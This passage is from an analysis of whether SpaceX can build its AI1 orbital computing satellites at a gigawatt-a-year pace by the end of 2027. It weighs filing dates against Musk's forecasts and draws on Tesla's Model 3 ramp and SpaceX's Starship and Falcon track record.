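American securities law encourages this caution. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a serious misstatement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Congress gave companies more protection for forecasts in 1995, but it excluded initial public offerings. SpaceX could have faced lawsuits if it had put an early date in the filing and missed it, but it took little legal risk by giving a late one.

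The 1995 protection can cover a company's forecasts once the company is listed, if it attaches adequate warnings. Andrea Williams, SpaceX's head of investor relations, opened the August webcast by saying that actual results "could differ materially" from the executives' predictions. Musk could then speak more freely on the webcast than the lawyers could when they drafted the filing.

Musk also sets some targets higher than he expects to reach. He set a goal of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling on the ground but forecast about 15, because he expected perhaps a quarter of the projects to run late. For Gigasat he has given only one figure, which he called his best guess.

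Neither the date in SpaceX's filing nor Musk's dates are neutral estimates. The filing's 2028 date is the earliest the company was willing to defend in court, and SpaceX did not promise that anything would fly that year. Musk's dates are closer to what would happen if most things went well.

### Has a prototype flown?

SpaceX hasn't announced any AI1 prototype flight. Its four Starship flights in 2026 carried only Starlink satellites and mock-ups of them. In late August, Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026) listed prototype testing and flight qualification, the tests that show a design can survive launch and space, among the steps still ahead. SpaceX had not said which flight would carry the first AI1 satellite or how many it would carry.

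None of the statements in the table includes a prototype launch in early 2027, which would give SpaceX most of a year to find faults before the factory had to run at full speed. The satellite due in the fourth quarter may itself be the prototype.

SpaceX took about two years to go from launching Starlink prototypes to making 120 satellites a month. It launched two prototypes in February 2018 and the first 60 test satellites in May 2019, and reached that production rate by early 2020. For AI1, it would have to go from a first flight to making about 560 satellites a month in less than three months.

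SpaceX moved faster with Starlink V3, going from a suborbital test to the first operational batch in about nine weeks. Even so, it doesn't expect to have 1,000 V3s in orbit until at least eight months after the test. V3 also had the advantage of a factory already making an earlier Starlink model.

SpaceX could use the same kind of short flight to test AI1's radiator. Warming a ton of computer, coolant and radiator by 60 degrees takes about seven minutes at 150 kilowatts, so half an hour in space might be enough to show whether the cooling works. Engineers would learn little about slow leaks, radiation damage or panel aging, which take weeks or months to appear.

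### First flight and full pace in the same quarter

If the first AI1 flies in the fourth quarter of 2027, SpaceX will then have at most 92 days to meet its year-end deadline for making 18 satellites a day, or 128 a week. Starting from one satellite a week, the factory would have to double its output seven times. If the launch were on October 15, that would mean doubling every 11 days.

The required number may be lower, because SpaceX seems to have enlarged the satellite. In late August, Ehsan and Channel Insider gave AI1's computing power as 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, up from the 120 and 150 that SpaceX listed on its website in June. With the larger version, a gigawatt a year would take 4,000 satellites at peak power (11 a day) or about 5,700 at average power (16 a day).

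A bigger satellite wouldn't necessarily reduce the mass that rockets have to launch per gigawatt. The 3-ton satellite in SpaceX's May letter to the FCC had enough solar array for about 175 kilowatts, which matches the new average. If the larger AI1 also weighs 3 tons, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh between 12,000 and 17,000 tons, close to the 14,300 tons implied by the June design.

The change also suggests that the design wasn't final in August. At 250 kilowatts, the radiator SpaceX described in June would reach about 113°C, too hot for the chips, so engineers would have to enlarge it. Such changes can affect how the satellite folds and which machines the factory needs, so SpaceX can't order all its production equipment with confidence until the dimensions stop changing.

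SpaceX could wait to start volume production until it has tested the first satellite in orbit. If it launched on October 15, 2027 and tested for about six weeks, production would begin around December 1, too late to meet the 2027 target. Amazon's satellite factory doubled its output roughly every two months as it grew from one satellite a month to a few dozen a week. At that pace, seven doublings from December 2027 would take until early 2029.

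If SpaceX waited, it would miss the date but perhaps not lose much money, since it could use the computers on the ground in the meantime. The larger expense would be trained workers and expensive machines standing idle while engineers studied one satellite.

SpaceX could instead start volume production before the test flight. If output rose linearly from July 1 to the full pace on December 31, SpaceX would have built about 1,150 of the original AI1s by December 1, when the first results came in. Their computers alone would be worth about $3.6 billion, at $3.1 million per satellite. Every satellite could have the same flaw in a weld or hinge.

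The Pentagon took this second course with the F-35 fighter, which it put into production before flight tests were far along. Frank Kendall, then its acting head of acquisition, called the decision "acquisition malpractice" in 2012. Government auditors later estimated the cost of fixing aircraft already built at about $1.7 billion.

SpaceX would have some protection against a similar bill. If Starship flew too rarely to keep up with the factory, most of the faulty satellites would still be on the ground, where technicians could repair them. If repairs cost $200,000 per satellite, fixing all 1,150 would cost $230 million, less than a day of the company's planned capital spending in late 2026, though the lost time would do more harm than the expense.

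SpaceX could also compromise by making solar wings and satellite bodies early and adding the computers after the test results arrive. It has taken similar risks with Starship, building the next rockets while still learning from the last one. But an outdated satellite design could mean scrapping a thousand satellites rather than one rocket.

### How Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week

Tesla set a similar target for the Model 3, its first mass-market car. In 2017 it told shareholders that it would be making 5,000 a week by the end of the year. The first cars left the line that July. In August, Tesla said it was confident of reaching the year-end rate and of making more than 1,500 cars in the third quarter, but it made 260 that quarter.

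Tesla moved the target to the end of March 2018, then to the end of June. It made 5,031 Model 3s in the last week of June, six months after the original date and almost a year after the first car. To reach that rate, it removed some of its automated equipment and built another assembly line in a large tent. An early bottleneck was the battery module line at its Nevada factory, where engineers had to redesign part of the process. AI1's radiator could cause a similar delay, since one late part can hold up a whole satellite.

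Tesla's record also shows why one good week is weak evidence for an annualized rate. In the three months after Tesla first built 5,000 Model 3s in a week, it averaged just over 4,000 a week. It didn't average 5,000 over a full quarter until the spring of 2019. If SpaceX announced a gigawatt rate based on its best week, it might need several more months before it could sustain that pace.

If Gigasat started production in the fourth quarter of 2027 and took as long as Tesla did to go from the first unit to the target rate, it would reach that rate in the fourth quarter of 2028. That would fit Musk's "significant scale in 2028", but not his June target.

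The comparison has limits. SpaceX needs to build 128 satellites a week, while Tesla needed to build 5,000 cars. SpaceX also ended June 2026 with $100 billion in cash and securities, whereas Tesla was running short of money in 2018. But Tesla already had a working car factory and had sold cars for years. It could also test a Model 3 on an ordinary road and recall it if something went wrong.

### Starship's missed dates and Falcon's met target

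SpaceX's own forecasts have been much less reliable for Starship than for Falcon, its established rocket family:

| Goal | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starship's first orbit | Within six months of September 2019 | September 28, 2026 |
| Starship flights in 2022 | About a dozen | None |
| Three more Starship flights after May 2025 | By about mid-August 2025 | Third flew on May 22, 2026 |
| First Starlink V3 launches | First half of 2026 | Suborbital in July, orbital in September |
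| Starship Flight 14 | End of August 2026 | September 28, 2026 |
| Falcon launches in 2022 | 60 | 61 |
| Falcon launches in 2023 | 100 | 96 |

*SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue* (Hill, 2026) confirms that September's flight was Starship's first to reach orbit. Starship had come close to orbital speed by March 2024, but SpaceX kept its test flights just short of orbit so that a ship with a failed engine would fall back to Earth by itself. The delay of more than six years therefore makes SpaceX's progress look slower than it was.

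The missed flight rates are more relevant to Gigasat. In May 2025, Musk predicted that the next three Starship flights would come three to four weeks apart. A ship exploded on a test stand the following month, and SpaceX spent the winter preparing a new version of the rocket. The three flights took almost a year. In August 2026, Musk predicted at least one flight a day within about a year, which would require far faster growth than his 2025 prediction. SpaceX has also announced a $100 billion spaceport in Louisiana, but Ehsan gives 2029 as the earliest date for its first launch, so it can't add flights in 2027 or 2028.

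SpaceX has met some of its Starship dates. In August, Musk said the company would try to catch both stages of the new version before the end of the year. In *Is Starmind Realistic?*, a post on an independent blog, Kennedy (2026) reports that the launch tower caught the ship after Flight 15 in November. If SpaceX can fly that ship again soon, Musk's forecasts of frequent flights will be easier to believe.

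The Falcon target for 2022 was ambitious too, since SpaceX had launched only 31 times the year before. But the company had been flying the rocket for more than a decade and reusing boosters for five years. To launch twice as often, it mainly had to prepare boosters and pads faster and build more upper stages. In 2023, it fell short of its launch target by only 4 percent.

These cases are too few to give a probability for Gigasat, and well-known failures are easier to find than targets SpaceX quietly met. But they suggest that SpaceX predicts growth well when it already has a working product and poorly when it is still developing one. AI1, its computer and the rocket that has to carry it are all still in development, so Musk's forecast of a gigawatt a year deserves much less weight than it would if AI1 had been flying for two years.
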